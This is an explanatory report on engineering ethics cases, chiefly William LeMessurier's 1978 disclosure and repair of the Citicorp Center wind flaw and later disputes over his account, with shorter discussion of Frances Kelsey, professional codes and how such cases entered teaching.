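# Engineers Who Disclosed Their Own Errors or Resisted Institutional Pressure

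## What are these cases, and why are they taught?

Engineering ethics deals with what engineers owe to the public, to their clients and employers, and to one another. Universities teach it mainly through cases, and most of the cases are failures, such as a bridge, aircraft or car that killed people after somebody ignored a warning. A smaller group concerns people who behaved well when it was hard to. Teachers call them exemplars, meaning real people whose conduct others can learn from. Much of their fame comes from two acts, self-disclosure (reporting their own errors) and resistance (standing up to institutional pressure).

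Self-disclosure is reporting one's own error to the people who can act on it or whom it endangers. In 1978, the prominent American structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered that the frame he had designed for Citicorp Center, a new 59-story tower in New York, could fail in the kind of storm that occurs about once every sixteen years. According to the Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier*, he told the architect's lawyer, the insurers and the bank that owned the tower, and welders reinforced it within months.

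Resistance is refusing to approve, sign or stay silent when an employer, client or applicant presses for it. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician rather than an engineer, reviewed new drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). From September 1960 to November 1961, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she and a handful of colleagues kept the US from approving thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and fetal deaths wherever doctors prescribed it to pregnant women.

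Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger, usually other people's, outside the normal chain of command. It differs from disclosing one's own errors and from resisting institutional pressure, though people often call both whistleblowing. In the Online Ethics Center's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety*, tenants sue their landlord over defects in their building, and the landlord's attorney hires an engineer as an expert witness. The engineer finds structural defects that the tenants don't know about and that he thinks put them in immediate danger. If he tells the tenants or the city, he is a whistleblower, because he didn't create the danger and he owes his report to the attorney.

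These cases are easily confused with whistleblowing. A whistleblower accuses someone else, and usually breaks a confidence to do it, whereas someone who discloses his own error risks his own reputation. When LeMessurier lectured at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) in 1997, the institute's ethics center described him as having blown the whistle on himself, but he had gone first to the people he worked for and their advisers. Kelsey did not have to leave the chain of command at all, because deciding on applications was her job.

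### Safety first, and the client's secrets

Engineers today learn that their first loyalty is to the public. The first code of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), however, covered only how engineers should treat each other and their clients. According to ASCE (2007), the society's board adopted the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" only in 1976, two years before LeMessurier found his error.

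Idealism was only one influence in those years. According to ASCE (2011), the Department of Justice told the society in early 1975 that it meant to bring an antitrust action over three of its canons, Arizona's attorney general objected to four provisions as unfair competition, and a series of scandals had shaken public confidence in engineers. The society took on its duty to the public in the same decade that it dropped its rules against competing on price.

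ASCE has since made the ranking explicit. In October 2020 it adopted the first comprehensive rewrite of its *Code of Ethics* in more than 45 years. The new code lists five groups to whom engineers owe duties and places clients and employers fourth, behind society, the natural and built environment, and the profession (ASCE, 2021). Under the code, protecting public health, safety and welfare takes precedence over every other responsibility. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) begins its own code with the "hold paramount" formula, and in its commentary contrasts engineers with lawyers and physicians, who owe their first duty to the client or the patient.

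Engineers also owe their clients confidentiality. Under the NSPE code, they may not reveal information without the client's consent "except as authorized or required by law or this Code". A separate section forbids them to disclose a client's confidential business affairs and has no exception for danger. So a client who wants a hazard kept quiet and an engineer who wants to report it can both cite the code.

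NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on ethical problems, has considered this conflict several times. NSPE's *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/ Client Request For Secrecy* reviews two of the earlier cases. In Case 89-7, an owner was selling an occupied 60-year-old apartment building "as is". He hired an engineer to test the structure and bound him to confidentiality. The structure was sound, but the owner told the engineer that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes. The engineer warned the owner that people could get hurt, briefly noted the conversation in his report, and told nobody else.

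The Board decided that he had acted unethically. It reasoned that the section on confidential business affairs, though it contains no exception, must be read with the rest of the code. A companion rule permits any disclosure that the code itself requires, and another requires engineers whose judgment "is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify the client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Since the code makes public safety paramount, the duty to notify overrides the duty of confidentiality. This argument treats the owner's refusal to repair anything as overruling the engineer's judgment, a step the Board took without much discussion. It seems a fair reading, though an engineer who had signed a confidentiality agreement might have wanted a clearer rule.

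Case 88-6 shows how far the duty extends. A city engineer found that the municipal sewage plant could not handle the waste from several large food-processing plants. Her superior, the city administrator, ordered her to discuss the problem only with him and warned her that her job was at risk. She raised it privately with other officials anyway, and he transferred responsibility for the whole sanitary system from her to a technician. The Board held that although she had already resisted and lost that responsibility, the code still required her to become a whistleblower and go to the proper authorities.

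The codes give engineers much less guidance on disclosing their own mistakes than on what to do when a boss overrules them. NSPE requires engineers to "acknowledge their errors" but does not specify whom to tell or by when. ASCE's current code does not mention an engineer's own mistakes; the closest provision is a duty to tell clients and employers in good time about the risks and limitations of one's work. In the 1998 opinion, the Board did consider an engineer who finds an omission in his own calculations, and decided that informing the client was not enough while the public remained in danger. The limited guidance may be one reason why teachers so eagerly adopted the example of a real person who had disclosed his own error.

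### Why the courses began with disasters

Michael Pritchard, a philosopher at Western Michigan University, saw this teaching develop. In *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics* (2024), he recalls a two-week workshop at IIT in the summer of 1979 for about a dozen ethics teachers and a similar number of engineers. A philosopher gave a lecture on ethical relativism that Pritchard thought was excellent, but the able engineer who asked the first question had not understood any of it.

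Case studies worked better. Some were invented, and others were already familiar to everybody in the room, such as a recent series of DC-10 crashes. When Pritchard built his own course, he gave his students the famous ones: the Bay Area Rapid Transit whistleblowers, the Goodrich brake scandal, the Ford Pinto, the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, Three Mile Island and the space shuttle *Challenger*. Such cases understandably caught on, since investigators had already done the research and nobody needed persuading that the stakes were real.

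He came to call them "big news, bad news" stories. He complained that they were depressing and might lead students to think engineering ethics was about nothing else. He also thought they were a poor fit for students' future careers, since most engineers never come near a newsworthy disaster. In 1990 he and his colleague James Jaksa, who taught communication, won a two-year grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to interview ordinary engineers about ethics in their working lives. They used the interviews to write more than 50 fictional cases about everyday problems.

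The cases were no longer big news, but they were still mostly bad news. Nearly every one involved pressure to do wrong or to avoid it, such as a bribe, a falsified report or an unwarranted shortcut. The last interview, at a small Denver firm that made safety belts for window washers on high-rise buildings, changed Pritchard's mind. The firm's belts already easily met the legal standard, but the head engineer was working unpaid evenings and weekends on a belt that would let the washers move their scaffolding faster. He was doing this because he knew that they took the belts off when nobody was looking, and that some of them had accidents. He told the interviewers, "You just do the best you can; and even that's usually not good enough."

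Pritchard and Jaksa suspected that their own questions had been part of the problem, because engineers who were asked about "ethics" talked about trouble. They went back to the NSF for money to ask engineers what they regarded as good or exemplary work. According to the award abstract, which Grantome reproduces, teaching must offer examples of commendable engineering if it is to encourage responsible practice that goes beyond avoiding wrongdoing. Pritchard and Jaksa planned to interview at least 20 engineers and managers, write up their stories, and look for the qualities of character behind good work and for whatever helped or hindered it.

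The first claim here is that a course covering only wrongdoing leaves out most of what a good engineer does. That seems plainly right, and the Denver engineer's case is enough to establish it. The second is that stories of good conduct will encourage students to act likewise. This is a prediction about behavior, which no number of such stories can settle.

Pritchard also noticed, with some embarrassment, that his complaint had never applied to one case from the 1979 workshop. James Taylor, a civil engineer at Notre Dame, had invented a young highway engineer who has leftover money to put new signals at one of two intersections. The urban intersection carries four times as much traffic as the rural one and averages two deaths a year, while the rural one averages one. New signals should halve the deaths at either. Most students choose the urban intersection, because that saves one life a year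 instead of one every two years. But the rural intersection is twice as deadly per vehicle, and the people who use it pay taxes too. Nobody in the case is tempted to do anything wrong, and neither choice would be reported in the newspapers.

### How Citicorp entered the curriculum

The examples that spread were less quiet. The Online Ethics Center, a website of teaching materials for engineering and science, chose five people as models for others in similar difficulty. They were LeMessurier; Roger Boisjoly, the rocket engineer who had argued against launching *Challenger*; Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides; Frederick Cuny, an engineer who organized disaster relief; and Inez Austin, who tried to prevent contamination from nuclear waste at the Hanford site in Washington State. Carson, like Kelsey, was not an engineer, and LeMessurier is the only one of the five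 known for reporting his own error. Boisjoly's objections failed, and he was honored only later. The host of his lecture *Engineering Ethics* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mentioned a 1988 prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science for what he did after the accident. Other teachers copied the list, and a course module from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong sends students to the Online Ethics Center to read about Austin's "heroic stand".

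LeMessurier's case spread fastest. For seventeen years almost nobody outside the repair had known how serious the danger was. On 29 May 1995, *The New Yorker* published a long article by a journalist who had heard the story from LeMessurier over a weekend at his house in Maine. Pritchard's project on exemplary engineers had three months left. The story was well suited to teachers who had been looking for dramatic examples of good conduct.

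By November LeMessurier was telling the story to engineering students at MIT. In January 1997 an ASCE journal for engineering educators reprinted the whole article, *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1997), with an abstract praising his "exemplary behavior" and "honesty, courage, adherence to ethics, and social responsibility". *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case*, a critical essay by Kremer from 2002, lists the uses that followed. A handbook for young architects also reprinted the article in 1997. Caroline Whitbeck's 1998 textbook *Ethics in Engineering Practice and Research* gave detailed accounts of two engineers, Boisjoly and LeMessurier. In 2000 the second edition of *Engineering Ethics: Concepts and Cases*, which Pritchard wrote with Charles Harris and Michael Rabins, opened its first chapter with a full-page photograph of the tower, then discussed *Challenger* and Cuny. That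 year a monograph for architects' compulsory continuing education also included the full article.

A few people did much of this work. Whitbeck wrote her textbook and contributed to the Online Ethics Center's page on LeMessurier, and Pritchard helped to write the 2000 book. They and the editors around them relied heavily on one magazine article, which three of the publications on Kremer's list reprinted. Any errors in the article would have carried over into the courses, and Kremer thought it had many.

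The story stayed in use despite his doubts. When LeMessurier died in 2007, Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, conceded that her ethics column "all too frequently focuses on unethical behavior" and devoted an installment to him as a model of the duty to hold public safety paramount. The choice is somewhat ironic given what Pritchard had wanted, because a designer who finds that his skyscraper may fall down is about as far from an ordinary career as the *Challenger* engineers are.

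We first need to establish what LeMessurier did in the summer of 1978, and whether later findings by engineers and critics support the textbook account. Kelsey's story needs the same check. What happened to Boisjoly, Austin and others who resisted and lost? When do people in any line of work report their own mistakes? Did LeMessurier and Kelsey have something the others lacked, such as the formal power to stop something from going ahead? Does hearing about them change what students later do? And could anyone act as they did inside the companies that now train the most capable AI models, where an employee may discover a flaw in a system already in use, or come under pressure to approve one that is not ready?

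## What did William LeMessurier do when he found the flaw in Citicorp Center?

Morgenstern based his *New Yorker* article mainly on LeMessurier's own account, but he also interviewed other people who had worked on the repair and read "Project SERENE", a confidential thirty-page document in which LeMessurier had set down the mistakes. Several people have therefore described the repair, but LeMessurier's own account, given more than a decade later, is almost the only evidence of how he found the flaw and what he thought afterwards. Former colleagues have since disputed parts of it.

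### A tower on four columns

Morgenstern traced the trouble to St. Peter's, a decaying Gothic church from 1905 that owned the northwest corner of the block Citicorp wanted. According to *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (Vardaro, 2016), a case study for architects, the church would sell only if the bank built it a new church on the same corner, with no connection to the tower and no columns passing through it. This meant the tower could not stand on columns at its corners. LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, instead put it on four columns nine stories high, one under the middle of each side, with a further support at the central elevator shaft. The corners hung 72 feet out over the church and a plaza.

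To carry the weight of the tower's corners back to the columns, LeMessurier designed a set of 48 huge diagonal steel braces behind the aluminum skin, which he first sketched on a napkin in a Greek restaurant. The braces stood in six tiers of eight, with two on each face forming a V, or chevron, about eight stories tall. Penn State's *Citicorp Center* explains that the braces pick up the building's weight in stages and lead it to the middle of each face, where the columns take it down. The braces also resist the wind.

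This scheme used so little steel that the frame weighed 25,000 tons, compared with 60,000 for the Empire State Building's. A light tower sways more, so LeMessurier had a tuned mass damper installed at the top for the tenants' comfort. It was a concrete block weighing about 400 tons, attached to springs and floating on a film of oil. Its inertia worked against the building's movement and could cut the sway by as much as half. The damper needed electricity to work and was not meant to keep the tower standing.

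The braces were too long to put up in one piece, so each had five joints, as Kremer notes. LeMessurier's design called for welded joints, which are as strong as the steel they connect. Bethlehem Steel, which was building the frame, thought welding excessive and offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit to use bolts. LeMessurier's New York office, a joint venture with an older Manhattan firm, accepted on 1 August 1974. His engineers told Bethlehem what forces the joints had to carry, Bethlehem designed bolts for those forces, and the engineers approved the drawings.

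The problem was the forces that LeMessurier's staff had given the steelmaker, Bethlehem, and he did not blame the company. In a recording used by the design podcast 99% Invisible, he says that Bethlehem designed "beautiful bolts and connections for the forces that my people gave them."

By his account, LeMessurier learned about the bolts only in May 1978, months after the tower had opened. He was planning two towers in Pittsburgh with similar braces, and a potential bidder had complained about the cost of welding. He phoned Stanley Goldstein, his partner in New York, to ask how well the welds had worked at Citicorp, and Goldstein told him the joints had been bolted instead. The news did not worry him, because bolts were a sound and ordinary choice and he didn't expect the New York office to consult him about every change.

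### How 40% became 160%

In June an engineering student, whose identity was unclear for decades, telephoned LeMessurier and said his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier answered that the professor didn't know what problem the designers had had to solve. He added that columns in the middle of each side were best placed to resist a quartering wind, which strikes a building at its corner and so loads two faces at once.

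He then decided that the subject would suit the class he taught at Harvard. New York's building code required calculations only for face winds, which strike one face of a building at a right angle, and LeMessurier had done those long before. Now he also calculated the effect of quartering winds. They raised the force in four of the eight braces in each tier by 40%. Vardaro adds that the force in the other four almost vanished.

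Simple geometry gives about the same answer. A wind on the corner acts like two winds, one on each face, each with about 71% of the force. In half of the braces the two effects cancel, and in the other half they add up to about 141% of the load from a wind on one face. In a conventional building with columns at its corners, the face wind is the worse case, so engineers were used to checking that one.

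The braces could easily take another 40%, but the bolts joining their sections could not, because the bolts carry only the difference between two forces. Wind puts some of the braces in tension, which tends to pull their sections apart, while the weight of the building presses the sections together.

If a face wind produces a tension of 100 in a brace and gravity produces a compression of 75, the bolts carry the difference, 25. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the tower's real loads.) A quartering wind raises the tension to 140, but the compression from gravity stays at 75, so the bolts carry 65, which is 160% more than before.

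The multiplier depends on how much of the tension gravity cancels. Morgenstern's figures of 40% and 160% are consistent only if gravity cancels three quarters of the tension, as in the example. If gravity cancelled half, the load on the bolts would rise from 50 to 90, an increase of 80%.

On 24 July LeMessurier flew to New York to find out whether his colleagues had allowed for quartering winds when they calculated the bolt forces. They had considered only face winds. He also found what he called a "subtle conceptual error", which made the problem worse.

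Engineers knew it was risky to subtract one large force from another and design for the small remainder. For column joints, the American Institute of Steel Construction therefore let them subtract only three quarters of a building's own weight from the wind tension, leaving the rest as a safety margin. The New York team had classed the diagonal braces as trusses, which were exempt from this rule, and subtracted all of the weight.

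Vardaro's example uses different round numbers, with a wind tension of 2 million pounds and a compression of 1.6 million. Subtracting all the compression leaves 400,000 pounds, which requires four bolts. Under the rule for columns, the engineer subtracts only 1.2 million, which leaves 800,000 pounds and requires eight bolts. On these figures the joints had half the bolts they should have had, even for a face wind.

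Applying the rule to the earlier example shows how the two mistakes combined:

| | Wind tension | Gravity compression | Actual load on bolts | Load to design for under the column rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face wind | 100 | 75 | 25 | 44 |
| Quartering wind | 140 | 75 | 65 | 84 |

In this example, the New York team had in effect designed for 25 when it should have designed for 84. The numbers are invented and bolts normally have some reserve strength, so the real joints were not necessarily that weak. But correcting one mistake would not have been enough, because bolts designed for 44, with the safety rule applied only to face winds, would still have fallen well short of 65.

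Whether this was self-disclosure depends on who made these errors. The Online Ethics Center attributes the misreading of the rules to "the contractors". Morgenstern's article attributes it to LeMessurier's own people and reports that he told the city about their mistake that August. He had not done the faulty calculation himself, but the design and the firm were his.

### One chance in sixteen

On 26 July LeMessurier flew to London, Ontario, to see Alan Davenport, whose wind-tunnel laboratory there had tested models of the tower during its design. LeMessurier asked him to compare the new calculations with the old data and not to go easy on him. Davenport's team confirmed that the 40% figure was right in theory, but found that the forces could go higher in a real storm because the tower would also vibrate. The team then calculated the wind forces on each structural member with and without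 the damper running.

LeMessurier took the figures to his summer house, on a small private island in Sebago Lake, Maine. He drove up on Friday, 28 July, and spent the weekend going through them joint by joint. The weakest joint was at the thirtieth floor, and if it gave way, the whole tower would fall. He compared the strength of that joint with New York's weather records. Without the damper, a storm strong enough to break it had one chance in sixteen of occurring in any given year. With the damper running, the chance fell to one in 55. (ASCE, reviewing a 2025 book about the crisis by Michael Greenburg, gives one in 50.)

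Engineers call the first of these a sixteen-year storm, which misleadingly suggests that the owners had sixteen years to act. LeMessurier correctly described the risk as one chance in sixteen "in any year, including that one."

The risk also accumulates over the years. If each year is independent of the others, the unrepaired tower's chance of surviving ten years is 15/16 to the tenth power, or about 52%, so its chance of falling is about 48%. With the damper always running, its chance of falling is about 17%. The true figure was somewhere between the two, depending on how likely the damper was to lose power in a big storm, when outages are more common.

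These were LeMessurier's own estimates, and later wind studies have cast doubt on the forces behind them. Vardaro also gives a wind speed for them of 70 miles per hour, but LeMessurier refused to name one when the insurers' lawyers pressed him a few days later. He told them that a wind's effect on a building depends on its direction and duration as well as its speed, so 80 miles per hour for fourteen minutes from the southwest might be worse than 85 for sixteen minutes from the northwest.

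On the island, LeMessurier considered staying silent. Davenport was the only other person who understood the full implications, and LeMessurier was sure Davenport would not speak out on his own. (Vardaro objects that any engineer who knew of the danger, presumably including Davenport, had a duty to act.) LeMessurier also considered suicide. He rejected silence because it meant gambling with other people's lives, and suicide because it seemed to him cowardly and melodramatic.

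LeMessurier then felt an almost giddy sense of power, which surprised him. "I had information that nobody else in the world had," he told Morgenstern. He came close to thanking God for making the problem so clear that he had no choice to make. The reaction is strange in the circumstances, which may be why it's one of the more believable details in the story. In the 1990s he described the decision more plainly to Liz Karagianis, who profiled him for MIT, saying he could not spend the rest of his life "just waiting for this building to fall down."

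He had also worked out the repair by then. LeMessurier was vain about the braces and had wanted people to see them, but Stubbins had insisted on putting them inside the tower's skin. As a result, welders could reach the joints from inside and cover them with steel plates. LeMessurier later said it had been "terribly important" to have a scheme ready before he spoke up.

### Lawyers, bankers and city officials

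On Monday, 31 July, LeMessurier tried to reach Stubbins, who was in California, and instead had lunch with Stubbins's lawyer, Carl Sapers, who was also a friend. Sapers advised him to consult his liability insurers before telling Citicorp. Someone at the insurance company then referred him to its attorneys in New York and warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else. The instruction lasted about a day; obeying it for long would have been a serious breach of his duty to the public.

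At nine the next morning LeMessurier faced a roomful of lawyers who, he recalled, "wanted to meet me to find out if I was nutty." They couldn't easily judge what he told them, so they sent for an engineer they trusted, Leslie Robertson, who had worked on the structure of the World Trade Center and had studied the aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes and floods. Robertson heard LeMessurier out and told the lawyers that if he was right, they had a very serious problem.

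The two men were not friends, and they disagreed at once about the damper. LeMessurier believed that people could safely stay in the tower except in the most violent weather, if emergency generators kept the damper running. Robertson agreed that it should run but refused to count on it, because nobody had shown that it worked as a safety device. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, he also argued that the emergency generators there had "lasted for fifteen minutes." LeMessurier remembered Robertson predicting that Citicorp would evacuate the tower within hours of hearing the news, and said that this nearly made him faint. Robertson did not remember saying so.

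Everyone agreed that Citicorp had to know. That evening LeMessurier flew back to Boston, went to Stubbins's house and told him. Stubbins winced, because the tower was his masterpiece, and agreed to go with him to New York in the morning.

On Wednesday, 2 August, they could not get past the secretaries of Citicorp's chairman, Walter Wriston, or its president. Stubbins eventually got an appointment with John Reed, the executive vice-president, who had an engineering background and had been involved in the tower's construction. LeMessurier explained the defect and how welders could fix it at night, inside small plywood enclosures, without damaging the tenants' offices. When asked the price, he guessed a million dollars. Reed thanked them and told them to wait for instructions.

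That afternoon Reed brought Wriston to LeMessurier's office. Wriston, one of the country's most influential bankers, was proud of the building. He offered his support and said he would handle public relations. Within hours, and three or four days after LeMessurier learned the odds, his office was arranging for the generators.

Morgenstern's account of this meeting emphasized Wriston's generosity, while LeMessurier told Karagianis that he "just didn't give them a choice." Both accounts can be true. Citicorp could have called in more consultants, disputed the figures or left everything to its lawyers, and any of these would have used up part of the hurricane season.

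The next day LeMessurier, Robertson and several colleagues met two Citicorp vice-presidents, Henry DeFord and Robert Dexter, who would manage the repair. LeMessurier proposed welding steel plates two inches thick over more than 200 joints. Robertson recommended the firm that had put up the steel for the World Trade Center. A few hours later two of its engineers examined an exposed joint on an unoccupied floor and agreed that the plan would work. The firm already had enough steel plate.

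Robertson prepared for the possibility that the repair would come too late. He recommended a company to fit the steel with strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, and had the readings sent to his office eight blocks away. When the telephone company was slow to install the lines, Wriston called the president of AT&T, and the lines were installed the next morning. Robertson also hired forecasters to predict the wind four times a day. He worried more about a tornado than a hurricane, because a hurricane would give some warning.

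On Friday he said that Citicorp needed a plan to evacuate the tower and the area around it, a subject LeMessurier had been dreading. On Monday, 7 August, he and the two vice-presidents went to the American Red Cross. Over several meetings the Red Cross, the police and the mayor's emergency office agreed that in a wind alert the city would clear the neighborhood and the Red Cross would mobilize between 1,200 and 2,000 workers to provide food and shelter. According to Vardaro, the Red Cross estimated that a collapse could kill 200,000 people. He gives the same figure for the number of people the plan would have evacuated, which is much more plausible.

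Repairing Citicorp Center required the city's consent. On Tuesday, 8 August, LeMessurier spoke for more than an hour to the acting building commissioner and nine other senior officials. He told them how a quartering wind affected the tower, how his own office had failed to notice the danger, and what he intended to do about it. They asked a few technical questions and praised his candor. Nusbaum, the project manager for the construction company, worried about a shortage of certified welders, so the officials let a trusted inspector test and certify new ones on the spot.

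Nusbaum later said, "If you're gonna kill a guy like LeMessurier, why should anybody ever talk?" That's a good argument for leniency, but the officials also had a practical reason for it. Hurricane season was under way, and LeMessurier, who understood the flaw best, was more useful to them as an ally.

That same morning the bank had given the public a different account, in a press release that called the work a precaution and included some material from LeMessurier. On Wednesday he learned that a *New York Times* reporter had been trying to reach him all afternoon. He called his lawyer friend Sapers for advice, then phoned the newspaper just after six o'clock and got a recorded message saying it had shut down. A strike had closed all the city's major papers, and most did not reappear until several weeks after the welding was over.

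### Welding at night

Work began almost immediately. Nusbaum would not allow welding during office hours because he feared the smoke would panic the tenants and set off every smoke detector in the building. Carpenters came at 5 p.m. to open the walls and put up the plywood enclosures. Welders worked from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., seven days a week, with the fire alarms off, and laborers cleaned up before the first secretaries arrived.

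LeMessurier decided the order of the repairs. After each stage he recalculated which joint was now the most dangerous and how rare a storm it would take to break it. The tower got safer much faster this way than if the welders had gone floor by floor.

Meanwhile, Robertson insisted on checking everything else in the structure, which LeMessurier found harrowing because each new doubt concerned his own design. Robertson suspected trenches for electrical wiring had weakened the floors, but tests showed the floors were sound. He also thought the columns might be slightly out of plumb and ordered additional bracing above the fourteenth floor.

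The worst moment came on Friday, 1 September, when Hurricane Ella, which had formed south of Bermuda two days earlier, was off Cape Hatteras with winds of 125 miles per hour and heading for New York. The emergency group met in Robertson's office at half past six in the morning. LeMessurier remembered that nobody dared to say they might have to "press the panic button". He reported that the welders had already fixed the most critical joints. He estimated that, with the damper running, the tower could now withstand a 200-year storm, up from the 55-year storm he had calculated at the end of July. A few hours later the hurricane turned out to sea, and by Saturday morning the skies were clear.

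So nobody found out whether the estimates were right. The weather watch ended on 13 September, and Robertson recommended dropping the evacuation plans the same day. The welders finished in October. By then, LeMessurier calculated, the tower could survive a 700-year storm without help from the damper.

### What it cost him

On 13 September Citicorp also notified LeMessurier and Stubbins that it expected them to reimburse it for the whole cost of the repair. Until then Wriston's managers had limited the lawyers' involvement. Nobody has published a firm total. LeMessurier, who had first guessed $1 million, recalled that Citicorp put the cost at $4.3 million, including management fees, while Nusbaum recalled that his company had spent $8 million on structural work alone.

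He went to the first meeting about the cost without lawyers and offered $2 million, which his insurers had agreed to pay. DeFord and Dexter tried to get more, but he thought they did so without much conviction. At a second meeting, with an insurance lawyer present, the bank accepted the $2 million and agreed not to seek anything from Stubbins's firm. Nobody sued. If the lower estimate of the cost was right, Citicorp paid more than half of it, a generous outcome for an engineering firm whose mistake had put a $175 million building at risk.

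LeMessurier expected his insurance premiums to go up. According to the Online Ethics Center, his secretary persuaded the insurers that he had "prevented one of the worst insurance disasters of all time", and they lowered his premiums instead. They had paid $2 million to settle a claim that could easily have included the tower, its neighbors and a great many deaths. Raising his premiums would also have given their other clients a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

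His professional standing also held up, though the evidence is limited. Vardaro lists an honorary membership of the American Institute of Architects in 1988 and one of ASCE in 1989. Hardly anyone knew about the flaw then, so these honors show that the repair had not damaged his reputation, but not how the profession treats an engineer who admits a mistake. The acclaim for his honesty came after 1995, when the danger was long past. In the late 1990s Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute gave him an honorary doctorate and praised his "insistence on integrity". The firm that bears his name, LeMessurier, still commends the tower for its "peerless execution" in *601 Lexington Avenue*.

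LeMessurier told his Harvard students that the most wonderful part of the story was that "when I did it nothing bad happened." Robertson, who had argued with him for much of that summer, admired him for being so forthcoming. Robertson told Morgenstern that engineers say any of them would have done the same, but that he had some doubts about that.

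## Does the Citicorp story hold up?

Robertson's praise carries weight because he saw the repair up close. But he could not vouch for what LeMessurier had known earlier, and the textbook story depends on that too. Within months of the *New Yorker* article, two senior engineers from LeMessurier's office disputed parts of it in the trade press. Kremer collected such objections, added his own, and presented them in April 2002 at a conference on ethics and architecture in New York. Since then, a lawyer has gone through the private files, and government engineers have questioned whether corner winds threatened the tower at all.

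### What he knew before 1978

LeMessurier said he did not examine quartering winds until the tower was full of tenants, and did not know about the bolts until Goldstein mentioned them on the phone. Two senior men in his firm remembered the events differently.

Robert McNamara was the managing principal for Citicorp in the Cambridge office from the start of conceptual design in 1970. He told Kremer that engineers of tall buildings customarily considered quartering winds at the time, and that LeMessurier had studied them for this tower and "concluded that the quartering wind did not govern the design". Goldstein, the partner in charge in New York, agreed that designers of tall buildings always consider them. He thought the bracing looked so simple that everyone wrongly assumed a frame strong enough for face winds could easily take quartering winds as well.

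McNamara's account of the bolts also contradicts LeMessurier's. He said he reviewed the steelmaker's proposal and took it to LeMessurier, and that they calculated together how much bolt stretch would add to the tower's movement. The Cambridge office then approved the idea, and the New York office approved the details on the steelmaker's drawings. McNamara wrote to Morgenstern in December 1995, less than seven months after the article appeared, so he did not first raise the matter to help a critic.

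Michael Greenburg, a lawyer and popular historian, found another witness for *The Great Miscalculation*, his 2025 book about the crisis. According to ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, the witness, a member of the New York firm in the joint venture, held LeMessurier's firm responsible for both the basic design and the switch to bolts.

These witnesses all had something at stake. Goldstein's office had approved the bolts, the New York partner had shared the liability, and McNamara had reviewed the change himself. They were also recalling the early 1970s more than twenty years later. LeMessurier had even more at stake, and he told Morgenstern his story some seventeen years after the decision about the bolts. Kremer cites letters, emails and annotations from the people involved, but no document from 1974 that would settle the question.

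The two stories about the bolts may not conflict much. McNamara describes a calculation of how much the tower would move, which matters mainly for comfort. LeMessurier could have been satisfied with the result, approved the bolts, forgotten the conversation and been surprised by them four years later.

The conflict over quartering winds is harder to explain away. If McNamara is right, LeMessurier found in June 1978, when he redid the calculation, that his own earlier conclusion was wrong. His disclosure that summer would then have been more personal than the textbooks suggest, since the mistake was his own and not only his firm's. His later accounts would also have been less honest, because they left that part out.

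Kremer holds LeMessurier at fault even if he never looked at quartering winds, because a designer who departs so far from normal practice has to go beyond the normal checks. Until late 1968, New York's code required frames to resist wind "from any direction", and the engineer Matthys Levy told Kremer that the requirement was still implicit in the later code. Park, Duthinh and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) read the later code more as LeMessurier did. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019), they concluded that a designer could reasonably have taken it to require checking only face winds for a square building.

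LeMessurier defended himself in the Project SERENE document by saying that winds from other directions on "ordinary rectangular buildings" were generally not discussed in the literature or the classroom. But Citicorp Center was not an ordinary building, and Kremer seems right that its designer should have checked quartering winds with great care. This doesn't disqualify LeMessurier as an example of self-disclosure, which requires an error to disclose, but it undercuts Morgenstern's suggestion that there was no negligence.

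### What he told the city and what he told everyone else

On the afternoon of 8 August 1978, LeMessurier told ten city officials the whole truth, but the public got a cover story that he had helped supply. In Canada, one of Davenport's assistants had mentioned that strong winds might be slightly more likely than the laboratory had predicted in 1973. LeMessurier first took this as more bad news. Later, according to Morgenstern, he saw that it could be useful and passed it to Citicorp to tell the press and the tenants.

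In its press release, the bank said the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". DeFord, the vice-president in charge of the repair, told the *Daily News* that the tower could already withstand a hundred-year wind. LeMessurier's estimate was a sixteen-year wind, or a 55-year wind with the damper running. After LeMessurier's briefing, the acting building commissioner, Blaise Parascandola, returned reporters' calls and gave them the same reassurance as the bank. In the next day's *Daily News*, he described the welding as protection against improbable winds of up to 150 miles per hour. Kremer points out that the strongest wind ever recorded in Manhattan was 113 miles per hour.

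The 17 August issue of *Engineering News-Record*, a construction trade magazine, reported that LeMessurier maintained the tower had "well over the structural support it requires" for the expected winds and that the new steel merely supplemented it. He would not say whether the work was necessary or optional. Of his actions that summer, this is the hardest to reconcile with his reputation, because he was speaking for himself to fellow engineers and his own calculations contradicted what he told them.

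Meanwhile, the Red Cross and the city were planning to evacuate 156 blocks. They intended to tell residents and workers only if a hurricane was approaching. They also did not consult St. Peter's, whose new church stood directly under the tower. Marani (2025), in *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis*, regrets that Greenburg does not reveal how the congregation felt about being left out.

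The danger ended in October 1978, but LeMessurier kept the crisis secret for years. In the early 1990s he began telling the story to his Harvard classes, and he told it to Morgenstern at length. In April 1995 he gave other engineers a paper, "Forty Years of Wind Engineering", which he introduced as an account of what he had learned from particular buildings. It discussed Citicorp Center at length but left out the crisis. The *New Yorker* had by then finished checking Morgenstern's article, which appeared less than two months later. In October 1995 LeMessurier told *Engineering News-Record* that he had needed "a few white lies" to hide the full extent of his concerns, and that he "wasn't ready yet".

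Kremer also reports that in the mid-1990s LeMessurier told an MIT audience he knew of an important fifty-story building that was "totally under-designed" and likely to collapse. He would not name it, and he said there were "a lot of them out there". If he meant this, he was neglecting the duty his hosts had invited him to talk about. He may have been exaggerating, though that would also be strange.

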